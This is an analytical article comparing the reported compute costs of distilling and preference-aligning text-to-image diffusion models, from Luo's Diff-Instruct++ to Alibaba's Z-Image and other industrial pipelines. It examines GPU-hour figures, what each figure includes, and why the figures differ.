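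The figure for distillation is also hard to reconcile with the stated amount of training, which was about 16,000 iterations with 1,024 images each. PixArt-α processes an image of this size as 1,024 tokens, and a forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight per token. At ten passes per image, the run would need about 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations. Four A100s at peak speed could perform 2.2 × 10²⁰ in two days. The run would therefore have needed 93 per cent of peak speed, but most of the networks Epoch AI measured reached between 30 and 75 per cent. Luo may have counted assistant and student updates as separate iterations, which would halve the work.

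#### "Hundreds of A100 GPU days"

Luo calls this cost surprisingly low and contrasts it with industry models, which the paper says require "hundreds of A100 GPU days". The paper does not name those models or say which stages of their training the figure covers. The table it cites for the costs lists each model's steps, architecture, size and quality scores, but not its compute cost.

That table includes DMD2's version of SDXL, which took about 60 hours to train on 64 A100s, or 3,840 GPU-hours. That is 160 GPU-days, so "hundreds" is a slight exaggeration, but DMD2 still used 20 times as many GPU-hours as Luo's distillation stage, which is the right comparison because DMD2 does not optimize an explicit reward.

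Most of the efficiency gap comes from DMD2's larger model and images, though Luo attributes it to not needing image data. DMD2 uses 500,000 real images to train a discriminator that tries to distinguish them from the student's. Its one-step version trained for 25,000 iterations of 128 images, or 3.2 million images, compared with about 16 million for Luo, so it used about 100 times as much GPU time per image. Five assistant updates instead of one explain a factor of 2.6. SDXL has more than four times as many weights as PixArt-α and makes pictures with four times as many pixels, which explains a factor of roughly 17. Together these come to about 45, leaving a factor of little more than two for the discriminator, the use of only two images per GPU at a time, and everything else.

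If the claim refers to pre-training, the comparison is also uneven because Luo started from the published weights of PixArt-α. The 16 GPU-days don't include the compute used to pre-train that model.

Alignment with DI++ took 192 GPU-hours, more than the 128 TPU-hours that Clark and colleagues used for DRaFT-LV, and far more than the 41 A800-hours that SmPO took on SD1.5, a slightly larger model. DI++ uses little compute per image, but it processes many images. At the speed reported for distillation, 192 A100-hours would cover about 16 million images, 100 times as many as the DRaFT-LV run used.

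#### Distillation has become cheaper

DMD2's total is also an outdated benchmark. Later methods report much lower costs for the distillation stage:

| Method | Teacher | Processor-hours | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2 (2024) | SDXL | 3,840 | A100 |
| Diff-Instruct, as run by Luo (2024) | PixArt-α | 192 | A100 |
| DMDX (2025) | SDXL | 2,240 | A100 |
| 1.x-Distill (2026) | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 71 | A100 |
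| 1.x-Distill (2026) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 104 | A100 |
| eDMD (2026) | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 74 | NPU |
| eDMD (2026) | FLUX.2-klein-4B | 157 | NPU |
| eDMD (2026) | FLUX.2-klein-9B | 477 | NPU |

*Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) reports the DMDX figure of 2,240 GPU-hours. The first stage, which includes collecting training pairs from the teacher, took 1,760 GPU-hours. The second stage, which matches the distributions, took 480.

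*1.x-Distill* (2026) reports the largest drop in compute. Distilling a teacher with 8 billion weights took 104 GPU-hours, less than 3 per cent of DMD2's total for a much smaller teacher. The 104 GPU-hours cover two training stages, of 40 and 64 GPU-hours, but seem to leave out up to 30 more spent distilling an eight-step model that supplies reference images for the second stage.

The *eDMD* (2026) runs used 16 neural processing units (NPUs), so their hours can't be compared directly with the others. The study also ran its own version of DMD2 on the same machines, and on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, eDMD passed that version's best result after 1.1 hours, or about 18 NPU-hours. The 1.x-Distill and eDMD students take a few steps to make an image, while Luo's takes one. The totals in the table exclude training on an explicit reward.

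### Diff-Instruct*: a different penalty

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *David and Goliath*, applied the approach to SDXL at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and replaced the Kullback–Leibler penalty. They had found that DI++ tends to collapse towards painting-like pictures with oversaturated colours, which receive high rewards. They attribute this to the penalty, which is averaged over the student's own images and so penalises the student only slightly when it stops producing some kinds of picture.

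Their method, Diff-Instruct*, penalizes the distance between the two score functions directly:

D = ∫ w(t) E[d(s_θ(xₜ) − s_ref(xₜ))] dt, with d(y) = √(‖y‖² + k²) − k.

For small differences, d grows with the square of ‖y‖, but for large ones it grows only in proportion to ‖y‖. A few noisy images for which the networks' outputs differ greatly therefore can't dominate an update, though they could with a plain squared distance.

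Minimizing D seems to require knowing how the student's score function changes with the student's weights, which nobody can compute. Luo and colleagues get round this with an identity. For a given noisy image, the slope of log p(xₜ | x₀), averaged over all the clean images x₀ that could have produced it, equals the score function of the noisy distribution. With y = s_ψ(xₜ) − s_ref(xₜ), they use this to derive a loss that has the same gradient as D:

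−w(t) d′(y)ᵀ (s_ψ(xₜ) − ∇ log p(xₜ | x₀)).

The program can compute every part of this, since the last term depends only on the noise it added. But the gradient now also passes through the teacher and the assistant, because xₜ depends on the student. Backpropagating through three frozen predictions adds about three passes, so each image takes about 13 passes instead of 10, and the program has to store more intermediate results.

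Luo and colleagues started from DMD2's one-step SDXL and trained on 2.2 million prompts with PickScore as the reward. They published the time the model takes to generate images but not the time or hardware used to train it, so the compute used for alignment is unknown. The finished model's total compute would also include DMD2's roughly 3,840 GPU-hours.

The evidence that the new penalty preserves variety is mixed. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images as a whole with a set of real ones, and lower is better. On captions of photographs, SDXL scored 15.9, DI++ 21.4 and Diff-Instruct* 19.1. After longer training, which produced its best preference scores, Diff-Instruct* rose to 21.2, close to DI++. The theory does not guarantee an advantage either, because the loss still averages over the student's own images. At nearly the same FID, however, Diff-Instruct* had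 a clearly higher HPSv2.1 score than DI++, 31.2 compared with 29.7.

### What distillation, guidance and reward each contribute

An aligned one-step generator differs from its teacher in three ways. Distillation reduces the number of steps, guidance adds an implicit reward, and the reward model adds an explicit one. Luo's experiments isolate the effect of the explicit reward. The table gives scores on ImageReward, which was also the training reward.

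| Model | Guidance weight | Reward scale | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α, 25 steps | – | – | 0.82 |
| One-step student | 4.5 | 0 | 0.74 |
| One-step student | 4.5 | 1 | 0.85 |
| One-step student | 4.5 | 10 | 1.24 |
| SD1.5, 25 steps | – | – | 0.22 |
| One-step student | 1.5 | 0 | 0.29 |
| One-step student | 1.5 | 100 | 0.46 |
| One-step student | 1.5 | 1,000 | 0.82 |

For PixArt-α, distillation with guidance slightly lowered quality by this measure. A reward scale of 1 restored it, and a scale of 10 raised the student's score well above its teacher's. Raising the scale takes no extra compute per image, but it changes the pictures, which look more like paintings than photographs at a scale of 10. Other quality measures improved much less than the training reward.

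These numbers can't separate the effect of guidance from that of distillation, because every student in the table used guidance. Luo also trained a student with neither guidance nor reward, but shows only its pictures, which were realistic but poor in detail. In the same comparison, the explicit reward alone gave vivid colours but small objects, and guidance alone gave attractive pictures with oversized objects and weak backgrounds. Luo judged a combination of the two best.

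In their SDXL experiments, Luo and colleagues report scores for students without guidance. They used PickScore as the training reward and ImageReward as a held-out measure. PickScore is multiplied by 100, as in earlier tables.

| Model | Guidance | Reward scale | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, 50 steps | – | – | 0.887 | 22.74 |
| DMD2 student, the starting point | – | – | 0.938 | 22.49 |
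| DI++ | none | 0 | 0.846 | 22.43 |
| DI++ | 7.5 | 0 | 1.058 | 22.53 |
| DI++ | 7.5 | 100 | 1.061 | 22.60 |
| Diff-Instruct* | none | 0 | 0.782 | 22.56 |
| Diff-Instruct* | 7.5 | 0 | 1.049 | 22.73 |
| Diff-Instruct* | 7.5 | 100 | 1.067 | 23.04 |
| Diff-Instruct*, longer training | 7.5 | 100 | 1.140 | 23.31 |

Guidance produced almost all of the improvement in ImageReward, the held-out measure. It raised the score by 0.21 with DI++ and by 0.27 with Diff-Instruct*, while the explicit reward added 0.003 and 0.018. The explicit reward mattered more for PickScore, the measure it was optimizing, but only Diff-Instruct* gained more from it than from guidance. Longer training further improved both measures, but there was no equally long run with guidance alone, so it is unclear how much of that improvement came from the reward.

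For these models, much of the apparent preference alignment comes from distilling with a guided teacher, which needs no preference data. PixArt-α may differ because the effect of the reward scale isn't comparable between models, or because success was measured with the training reward.

### Students that outscore their teachers

With guidance and no explicit reward, the one-step SDXL students scored higher on ImageReward than SDXL did in 50 steps. SenseFlow, a 2025 method for distilling large flow-matching models, also produced students that beat their teachers on preference scores. A student that matched its teacher's distribution exactly would get the same average score, so these students must differ from their teachers in ways that raise their scores. One likely cause is a loss of variety, since a student can raise its average by concentrating on typical, well-composed pictures. Consistent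 with this, further distillation with guidance raised the ImageReward of DMD2's student on the photographic captions from 0.82 to 0.91 but worsened its FID from 15.8 to 21.6.

*Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "teacher ceiling" for the limit on a student that only imitates its teacher. It introduces DMDR, a method that merges the two stages DI++ keeps separate. After a preparatory stage, the student learns from the teacher and from a reward at the same time. The reward moves the student towards pictures that the teacher rarely makes, and distillation keeps it from exploiting the reward model's flaws. Both play the same roles in the DI++ gradient, but DMDR combines them while the student is still learning to generate images in a few steps. In principle, joint training could save most of a separate alignment run, which in Luo's case was half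 of the total.

Three papers from 2026 integrate distillation and reward optimization more closely. *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* builds on the idea of matching a distribution already reweighted by reward. *R_dm* treats distribution matching itself as a reward, and *Guiding Distribution Matching Distillation with Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses reinforcement learning to guide the distillation.

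A simpler way to raise the limit on the student's quality is to choose a better teacher. Luo and colleagues replaced SDXL as the teacher with a version that other researchers had already aligned with Diffusion-DPO, and left the rest of the method unchanged. The student's HPSv2.1 score rose from 31.2 to 32.3, and its ImageReward from 1.14 to 1.21. Training the student takes no more compute with such a teacher, but aligning the teacher first does. Lu and colleagues used 976 A800 GPU-hours to run Diffusion-DPO on SDXL, about five times what Luo and colleagues report for aligning the PixArt-α student.

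## What do large industrial pipelines spend, and on what?

Luo compared the 16 GPU-days behind the best Diff-Instruct++ model with the "hundreds of A100 GPU days" of unnamed industry models. Few companies publish a figure that would let anyone check such a comparison. Alibaba is an exception. In November 2025 it released Z-Image, a generator with 6 billion weights. In *Z-Image* (2025), the company's Z-Image Team set out the compute for the whole model, priced at $2 per hour of an Nvidia H800:

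| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training at low resolution | 147,500 | $295,000 | 47.0% |
| Pre-training at mixed resolutions, including editing | 142,500 | $285,000 | 45.4% |
| Post-training | 24,000 | $48,000 | 7.6% |
| Total | 314,000 | $628,000 | 100% |

The whole model took about 13,000 GPU-days, including 1,000 for post-training, on faster processors than Luo's A100s. If Luo's figure of "hundreds" referred to post-training, it is too low for this model.

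The 24,000 hours are only a rough measure of the compute used for alignment. They presumably include distillation, which the team did mainly to make the model faster. The team does not break the hours down by stage or say whether they include training the reward model and the editing version of Z-Image. A cost estimate based on processor rental prices also leaves out salaries and annotation.

### Z-Image after pre-training

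The Z-Image team used supervised fine-tuning on strictly selected images with very detailed captions to narrow the range of pictures the model produces. This can make a model forget rare concepts, so the team sampled images of those concepts more often and images of common ones less often.

They also fine-tuned several copies of the model, each to favour a different strength, such as following instructions strictly or producing attractive pictures. The final model is a weighted average of the copies' weights. Averaging takes almost no compute, but every copy needs its own training run.

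The fine-tuned model needs about 100 network passes per picture, including guidance. The team distilled it into Z-Image-Turbo, which needs eight. Their first attempts used standard distribution-matching distillation, and the student's pictures lost fine detail and shifted in colour. To find the cause, they separated two effects that the method combines. In the notation of the previous section, the difference that drives the student can be written as

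s_ψ(xₜ, c) − s̃(xₜ, c) = [s_ψ(xₜ, c) − s_ref(xₜ, c)] − (ω − 1) [s_ref(xₜ, c) − s_ref(xₜ)].

The first bracket compares the student with the unguided teacher, and the second is the contribution of guidance. The team concluded that the student learns to generate in few steps mainly from guidance, while the first bracket mainly stabilizes training and removes artefacts. Giving each part its own schedule of noise levels restored the detail and colour. The team's conclusion agrees with Luo and colleagues' SDXL results, in which guidance accounted for almost all of the gain on the held-out measure.

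The team then added an explicit reward to the distillation, using DMDR, which trains a student on its teacher and a reward together.

The team then did further reward training with a reward model that scores how well a picture follows the prompt, how artificial it looks and how attractive it is. To collect labels for prompt-following, they split each prompt into subjects, attributes, actions, spatial constraints and style. Raters click on the elements the picture gets wrong, and the score is the fraction of elements it gets right. This gives the reward model more information than a single choice between two pictures.

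The team divided the work between two methods:

- DPO handled text rendering and object counting, where an answer is either right or wrong. A vision-language model proposed the preference pairs and people checked them. Training began with single words and small numbers of objects, and moved on to complex layouts.
- GRPO handled realism, attractiveness and the finer points of following instructions, using a combination of the reward model's scores. The team found the combination much more effective than a single reward.

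The before-and-after pictures for this stage start from the distilled model, so the reward training apparently came after distillation. That order would save a lot of compute, because the distilled model needs eight passes to generate each training image instead of 100.

Z-Image-Turbo is therefore both an industrial model and a distilled one, with rewards applied during and after distillation. Luo's method and Alibaba's pipeline use much the same components but differ in scale and scope. Z-Image-Turbo came eighth overall and first among open models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which ranks models by people's blind choices between pictures. The team uses sample pictures to illustrate what each stage contributed, but these can't show how much of that ranking came from the 7.6 per cent.

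### Pipelines at other companies

Alibaba's Qwen team describes two other models in *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) and *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). *Seedream 4.0* (2025) covers ByteDance's commercial generator, and *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) covers Tencent's open model with 80 billion weights. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) and *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), by a team from Huawei and several universities, each describe an open model.

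| Model | Main stages after pre-training | Reward signals | Human work | Compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | Fine-tuning, distillation with rewards, DPO, GRPO | Three qualities, plus checks of text and counting | Rating pictures, checking pairs | 24,000 H800 GPU-hours |
| Qwen-Image | Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | Preference pairs, a reward model | Annotating fine-tuning images | None |
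| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Fine-tuning, GRPO; separate distilled version | Five reward models | Preference labels, data review | Training steps only |
| Seedream 4.0 | Continued training, fine-tuning, human-feedback training, distillation | Not specified | Preference feedback | None |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Fine-tuning, DPO in two rounds, MixGRPO, SRPO, ReDA, distillation, pruning | Several proprietary reward models | Annotated examples, over 100 evaluators | None |
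| ERNIE-Image | Fine-tuning, DPO, distillation | Human preference pairs | Screened annotators | None |
| Boogu-Image-0.1 | Fine-tuning, limited reinforcement learning | Anatomy and text rendering | Blind comparisons | About $400,000 for the base model |

Distillation is a normal part of these pipelines. The distilled Qwen-Image-2.0 model needs four passes per picture, HunyuanImage 3.0's needs four to eight, and ERNIE-Image's needs eight. The order of distillation and reward training varies. The Qwen team names the base model as the teacher for its distilled version, so that version may not have inherited any of the reward training.

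Several teams limit their use of online reinforcement learning. The Qwen team used DPO for most of Qwen-Image's preference training because it takes less compute, and kept GRPO for small refinements. For ERNIE-Image, Baidu's team found that a few steps of DPO were enough when the starting model was already strong. The Boogu team restricted reinforcement learning to distorted anatomy and text rendering, partly to save compute on repeated sampling and reward scoring, and partly to preserve variety. Two recent Seedream models produced glamorous faces wearing makeup for the prompt "a sixty-year-old Chinese woman", and the Boogu team attributes this to heavy training on aesthetic rewards.

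For Qwen-Image-2.0, the Qwen team reduced the compute for GRPO itself by using guidance to generate images but training only on the prediction made with the prompt. Using guidance in both places takes two generation passes and two training passes per sampling step, equivalent to eight forward passes. Dropping it from training removes one training pass and reduces the total to five. Black and colleagues found that DDPO deteriorated when they trained without guidance, but the Qwen team reports better textures and realism, based on side-by-side pictures.

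HunyuanImage 3.0 uses methods with low published compute figures as individual stages in a large pipeline. The third of its five alignment stages is MixGRPO and the fourth is SRPO, both covered earlier. The last is ReDA, an in-house method that moves the model's images towards a set with high rewards. Tencent's team used different stages to address different faults, with DPO reducing distortions and SRPO addressing oversaturated colours and poor skin texture. The 5.3 H20 GPU-hours that SRPO took on FLUX.1-dev therefore cover only one such correction, on a model that had already had other training.

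### What companies disclose

Z-Image is the only model in the table with a published split between pre-training and post-training compute. ByteDance's team reports that Seedream 4.0's design made training more than ten times as efficient as Seedream 3.0's, but doesn't give either model's total training compute. Tencent's team describes seven steps after pre-training but gives no compute figures for them.

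The Qwen team reports that Qwen-Image-2.0 had about 10,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, after 700,000 steps of pre-training and 250,000 of continual pre-training. Fine-tuning used the same resolutions and batch sizes as continual pre-training, so it probably took about 4 per cent as much compute. The team gives no step count for the GRPO stage, which uses far more compute per training image.

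Boogu-Image-0.1 is the only 2026 model here with a published cost. Its team says that training the 10-billion-parameter base model on 208.62 million distinct images cost about $400,000, which would buy about 200,000 GPU-hours at Alibaba's price of $2 an hour. The team calls the cost "theoretical", which suggests they calculated it from the final training recipe and didn't include everything the project spent.

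Newer reports still don't routinely disclose GPU-hours. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), published in October by the Chinese company MOSI and its university partners, lists 5.09 million pre-training steps in four stages for a model with 5 billion weights. That count can't be converted into GPU-hours without knowing how long each step took. Outsiders know even less about leading closed systems such as OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, whose internal practices remain largely undisclosed, as the Boogu team notes.

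### What the larger budgets buy

An academic run usually trains an existing model on one or two rewards. A company needs a model that does well at everything its customers might ask for, and improving one quality can damage another. Qwen-Image-2.0 has separate reward models for attractiveness, prompt-following and portraits, and two more for editing. The Qwen team put the scores on comparable scales and kept adjusting each reward's weight during training so that none would dominate. Every additional reward model needs its own labels and training, and adds more scoring during reinforcement learning.

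Higher resolution increases the compute per image. Many academic runs use images of 512 × 512 pixels, while the Qwen team fine-tuned at up to 2,048 × 2,048 and ByteDance trained at up to 4,096 × 4,096. At the same compression, a 2,048 × 2,048 image has 16 times as many tokens as a 512 × 512 one. The runs also process many images. Qwen-Image-2.0's fine-tuning took 10,000 steps with batches of 4,000 to 16,000 images, or 40 to 160 million images in total, counting repeats. Luo's distillation run processed about 16 million.

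#### Languages and editing

Text rendering is particularly demanding in Chinese, which has thousands of characters. The Boogu team found that their model could hardly draw a character it had never seen, and needed about 300 examples of each to draw it reliably. The 3,500 most common characters therefore have to appear at least 1.05 million times in total in the training images. When the team fine-tuned the model with this target, its score on a Chinese text-rendering benchmark rose from 0.906 to 0.954. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a GRPO stage focused entirely on prompts for Chinese and English text, including posters, product labels and interface elements.

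Training a model to edit pictures requires before-and-after examples, each with an instruction. Such examples are scarce, so the Z-Image team made several edited versions of each source picture and paired them in every possible way. Counting the original, a picture with four edited versions gives 20 ordered pairs. Training on these pairs takes more compute than ordinary text-to-image training because the network processes the tokens of both pictures, which doubles the number of image tokens if the pictures are the same size. The team also mixed in about four text-to-image examples for every editing example to keep the model's general quality from falling.

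#### Annotators and reward models

Baidu's team wanted a model that could rate images for aesthetic quality, but found that existing models gave odd ratings. One gave high scores to amateur photographs of group dancing in parks, and another was biased towards AI-generated images. The team therefore recruited annotators with backgrounds in art, design and photography, and admitted only those who passed a test of aesthetic judgement. It found that training alone did not reliably improve people who lacked this judgement.

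The annotators compared pictures two at a time in a Swiss-system tournament, which matches pictures of similar standing in each round. A tournament of 1,000 pictures needs 500 comparisons per round, whereas comparing every pair would take 499,500. When several people worked on the same tournament, their standards conflicted, so each annotator completed a separate tournament.

The team used the labels to fine-tune a vision-language model with 8 billion weights. On a benchmark of 1,000 images, its rankings correlated with the annotators' at 0.74, compared with 0.45 for the best existing model. The comparison favours Baidu's model somewhat, because the same annotation method produced both its training labels and the benchmark. Even so, a company using an existing scorer would have selected images, or trained a generator, according to preferences that differed from these annotators' preferences.

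Companies also train the language models that expand users' prompts. Most of these pipelines include one, called a prompt enhancer, because users often type only a few words. The Qwen team used reinforcement learning to train its enhancer, which has 9 billion weights. During training, the enhancer writes several versions of a prompt, the image model generates a picture from each, and other models evaluate the results. The image model's own weights stay fixed, but it has to keep generating images throughout the training.

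#### Repeated rounds and discarded experiments

A commercial model goes through this process more than once. The Qwen team collects failures from tests and users, and a program sorts them by cause. The team responds by changing the rewards, adding training data or changing the prompt enhancer, then trains the model again and looks for new failures. Alibaba's Z-Image team runs a similar cycle for its reward model and captioning model, in which people correct the labels that fail checks.

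Some compute also goes into experiments that never become part of the product. The Boogu team first planned to pair their image model with a language model of 72 billion weights, but dropped the design because it needed too much compute. They also tested how often a model must be trained on images of an unfamiliar person before it can draw that person reliably. They mixed 170 photographs of one volunteer, repeated many times, into a fine-tuning set of 12.6 million images and trained on 128 processors. The face became fully recognizable after 8,000 to 9,000 steps of 1,024 images each. The test processed about 9 million images, more than half as many as Luo's distillation run, and Boogu's image model has about 17 times as many weights as Luo's. Alibaba's 314,000 GPU-hours cover the training of a finished model, and Boogu's $400,000 is a theoretical cost, so both figures probably exclude experiments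 like these.

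## Why do the reported costs differ so much?

Published totals for training an image model after pre-training range from about 5 to 24,000 GPU-hours. Only the last row of the table includes pre-training. The row for GRPO on mixed rewards comes from *Flow-OPD* (2026), a paper on combining several specialised image models into one. The run in that row trained a single model on three kinds of reward in turn and took about 50 hours on 32 H800s.

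| Run | Model, billions of weights | Image width, pixels | Processor | GPU-hours | Work counted | Also left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRPO | FLUX.1-dev, 12 | – | H20 | 5.3 | Reward training | Training the reward model |
| PNAPO | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 2 | – | H800 | 20.8 | Preference training | Training the reward model, perhaps making the images |
| SmPO | SD1.5, 0.86 | 512 | A800 | 41.3 | Preference training, reward model | Making and labelling 851,293 pairs |
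| FDFO, 200 epochs | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 2.5 | 512 | H200 | 90 | Online reinforcement learning, LoRA | Training the reward models, tuning |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | FLUX.1-dev, 12 | – | A100 | 250 | Online reinforcement learning | Tuning |
| Diff-Instruct++ | PixArt-α, 0.6 | 512 | A100, perhaps H800 for half | 384 | Distillation, alignment | Training the reward model, four other alignment runs |
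| Diffusion-DPO | SDXL, 2.6 | 1,024 | A800 | 976 | Preference training | Making and labelling 851,293 pairs |
| GRPO on mixed rewards | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 2.5 | 512 | H800 | 1,600 | Online reinforcement learning, LoRA | Training the reward models |
| DMD2 | SDXL, 2.6 | 1,024 | A100 | 3,840 | Distillation | Collecting 500,000 real images |
| Z-Image, post-training | Z-Image, 6 | up to about 1,500 | H800 | 24,000 | Everything after pre-training | Annotation, probably discarded experiments |
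| Z-Image, whole model | Z-Image, 6 | 256 to about 1,500 | H800 | 314,000 | Pre-training and post-training | Annotation, probably discarded experiments |

### Diff-Instruct++ and Z-Image

Alibaba's 314,000 GPU-hours are about 820 times Luo's 384. *Z-Image* presents Alibaba's total as modest and reports that leading models often need orders of magnitude more. Comparing Luo's figure with one of those models would give an even larger ratio.

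Pre-training alone accounts for a factor of 13. Luo started from the published weights of PixArt-α, so the matching figure for Z-Image is its 24,000 hours of post-training, which presumably also covers both distillation and reward training. Those 24,000 hours are 63 times Luo's total. The remaining adjustments are for faster processors, a larger model and larger pictures:

| Adjustment | Factor | Z-Image as a multiple of Luo's run |
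|---|---|---|
| None | – | 820 |
| Count post-training only | ÷ 13 | 63 |
| Convert H800-hours to A100-hours | × 1.7 to 3.2 | 110 to 200 |
| Allow for ten times as many weights | ÷ 10 | 11 to 20 |
| Allow for four times as many pixels | ÷ 4 | 2.7 to 5 |

Adjusting for the processor widens the gap, because an H800 does more work in an hour than an A100. How much more depends on whether memory or arithmetic limits the job. If Luo ran the alignment stage on H800s, as one of the paper's tables indicates, the final multiple falls to between 2 and 2.4.

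The pixel adjustment is the least certain. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives training times on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at two image sizes, and quadrupling the pixels multiplied the GPU-hours by only 2.5 to 3.6. But those runs trained a network that scores images, and a generator's attention layers could push the factor above four. Z-Image also makes pictures up to about 1,500 pixels wide, the largest of which have nearly nine times as many pixels as Luo's, and Alibaba doesn't break down the post-training hours by size. At the extremes of all these adjustments, the remaining multiple could be from about 1 to 8. It could change by another factor of two if one program used its processors more fully than the other.

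The remaining difference reflects Z-Image's extra training, which included several fine-tuned copies, distillation, DPO, GRPO and perhaps an editing model. A three- or fourfold difference is about what one would expect from these additions. The comparison therefore gives no reason to think that Luo's method aligns a given model with less compute than Alibaba's methods do.

With the same adjustments applied in reverse, Luo's two stages would take about 15,400 A100-hours, or 4,800 to 9,000 H800-hours, on a model of Z-Image's size making pictures 1,024 pixels wide. This assumes the same number of training images would be enough. The estimate is well below 24,000 H800-hours, but the cost is still substantial, at $10,000 to $18,000 by Alibaba's price.

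### Passes per image and number of images

Even methods that start from the same model, and so need no adjustment for size, differ widely in compute cost. The most obvious reason is the number of passes per image, which is about 4 for Diffusion-DPO, 10 for one-step alignment and 160 for reinforcement learning with 40 sampling steps.

The number of passes per image is a poor predictor of total compute. Lu and colleagues spent 249.6 H800-hours running Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. FDFO took about 90 hours on the similar Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using H200s, which have about the same arithmetic speed. FDFO needs 40 times as many passes per image as Diffusion-DPO, so it must have used far fewer images, even allowing for its use of LoRA and possible differences in image size.

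The same trade-off appears with one-step alignment. Luo's method uses a sixteenth as many passes per image as FDFO but about 90 times as many images. FDFO generates 172,800 images in 200 epochs, for a total of about 28 million passes. Luo's alignment stage takes 160 million passes, based on the earlier estimate of 16 million images, through a network about a quarter the size of FDFO's.

### Noise in the updates

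How many images a method needs depends largely on how much each one contributes to the right change in the weights. Suppose that an image's contribution consists of a useful part of size g and random noise with standard deviation s. Averaging over n images leaves the useful part unchanged and shrinks the noise to s/√n, so the ratio of signal to noise is

g √n / s.

A method whose updates are twice as noisy as another's needs four times as many images for an equally reliable update. This helps explain FDFO's roughly 11-fold advantage over Flow-GRPO, which remains after removing software overhead.

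*Advantage Weighted Matching* (AWM, 2025) reports a similar gap. AWM matched Flow-GRPO's GenEval score of 0.95 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in about a sixteenth of the GPU-hours. On text rendering, it reached 0.96 accuracy in 58 GPU-hours, while Flow-GRPO took more than 400 to reach 0.90. Part of the saving comes from training on the ordinary denoising loss, which requires fewer passes per image. With 10 sampling steps and one noise level per image, that would explain a factor of about three. The remaining factor of five or six on GenEval must come from fewer images or more efficient code.

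A method can also use more compute per update to get a better signal. *TempFlow-GRPO* (2025) describes a variant of Flow-GRPO that explores several branches at each sampling step. Sampling then requires about 4.5 times as much compute, while the training time per iteration is unchanged. At 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the variant needed about 100 training steps to match the PickScore that Flow-GRPO reached after 450. Total training time fell by a smaller factor, to between a third and a half of Flow-GRPO's at higher resolutions.

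### LoRA, reward models and software

LoRA reduces compute only modestly. Measured in passes, it saves a quarter of the work in both Diffusion-DPO (three passes per image instead of four) and 40-step reinforcement learning (120 passes instead of 160). In one-step alignment, using LoRA for both the student and the assistant would save a fifth.

Other factors can matter more, as Lu and colleagues' figures show. They trained all the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium but used LoRA for FLUX.1-dev, which has six times as many. Given its size and LoRA's saving, FLUX.1-dev should have taken about 4.5 times as many GPU-hours as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. It took 1.7 times as many, whether the method was PNAPO or Diffusion-DPO. Something else must explain the gap, such as fewer images, smaller images or better use of the GPUs.

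The size of the reward model matters mainly when generating an image takes little compute. Based on McAllister and colleagues' timings, the 7-billion-parameter judge adds 2 per cent to the time for a 40-step image, but would add 27 per cent to the time for the ten passes of one-step alignment, even without a backward pass.

The choice of reward can also affect how much compute reinforcement learning takes. *FlowAWR* (2026), which introduces another online method, reports that one update of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 0.13 GPU-hours for text rendering, 0.23 for PickScore or HPSv2.1, and 0.25 for GenEval. Some of this difference may come from other settings that varied between the tasks. A harder reward also takes more updates. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Flow-GRPO needed about four times as many GPU-hours for GenEval as for text rendering.

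Software can also nearly double the compute a run needs, since the overhead of Flow-GRPO's official code rises to 87 per cent at 10 sampling steps. None of these causes could produce a tenfold difference alone, but their effects multiply. Full training instead of LoRA, a reward that doubles the compute per update and inefficient code could together make one run use five times as much compute as another with the same algorithm and number of images.

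### Where the run stops

Reported compute also depends on which checkpoint researchers choose to report. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a paper on video models, calculates the total by multiplying the number of GPUs by the seconds per training step and the step selected. Its own method kept improving until step 1,500, which took 158 A100-hours. A rival, VideoAlign, peaked at step 500, so its reported total was less than a third as high. This way of counting can make a method that collapses early appear to need little compute. The paper gives no total for an offline DPO method, because that method trains on stored videos and generates none.

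Another way is to measure how long a new method takes to match an older one's best result. *WTF?!* (2026) does both for several methods on the same eight H100s and warns that the resulting ratios can't be compared with each other because the endpoints differ.

Collecting results from many papers makes costs harder to compare. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists methods that all started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but it gives training steps for some and GPU-hours for AWM. Two others stopped at step counts chosen to match Flow-GRPO's, so their scores are not their best. The survey credits AWM with speed-ups of 8 to 24 times, while the AWM paper, *Advantage Weighted Matching*, reports 7 to 35 times, depending on the model and the reward. The two papers may draw on different versions of the same experiments.

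### Compute that others paid for

Every run in the table that used little compute started from models or data that others had made. Luo used PixArt-α, a large text encoder, a reward model trained on human judgements, and 10 million captions written by a vision-language model. *Flow-OPD* uses published Flow-GRPO models as three of its teachers. The scoring networks in *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* took only 7 to 10 GPU-hours each at the smaller size because they reuse existing reward models.

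Large projects also benefit from compute spent on earlier models. Alibaba's team trained Z-Image without images from other generators, but used one existing model to filter out captions that didn't match their pictures and another to expand users' prompts.

The argument for leaving out inherited compute is that it has already been used, and no choice of alignment method can recover it. Anyone aligning PixArt-α today can download the weights for free. If every project that used the weights counted the compute that went into them in full, the same compute would appear in hundreds of totals. Inherited compute also doesn't affect the difference in total compute between two methods that start from the same weights.

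The compute cost of an existing component doesn't cancel out of a comparison when only one of the methods needs it, as with ShortFT's distilled model or the DPO-aligned teacher that improved Diff-Instruct\*. The sunk-cost argument also doesn't help a developer who has no suitable component to reuse, for example because no reward model covers the language or the kind of picture they need. They would have to build the missing parts themselves.

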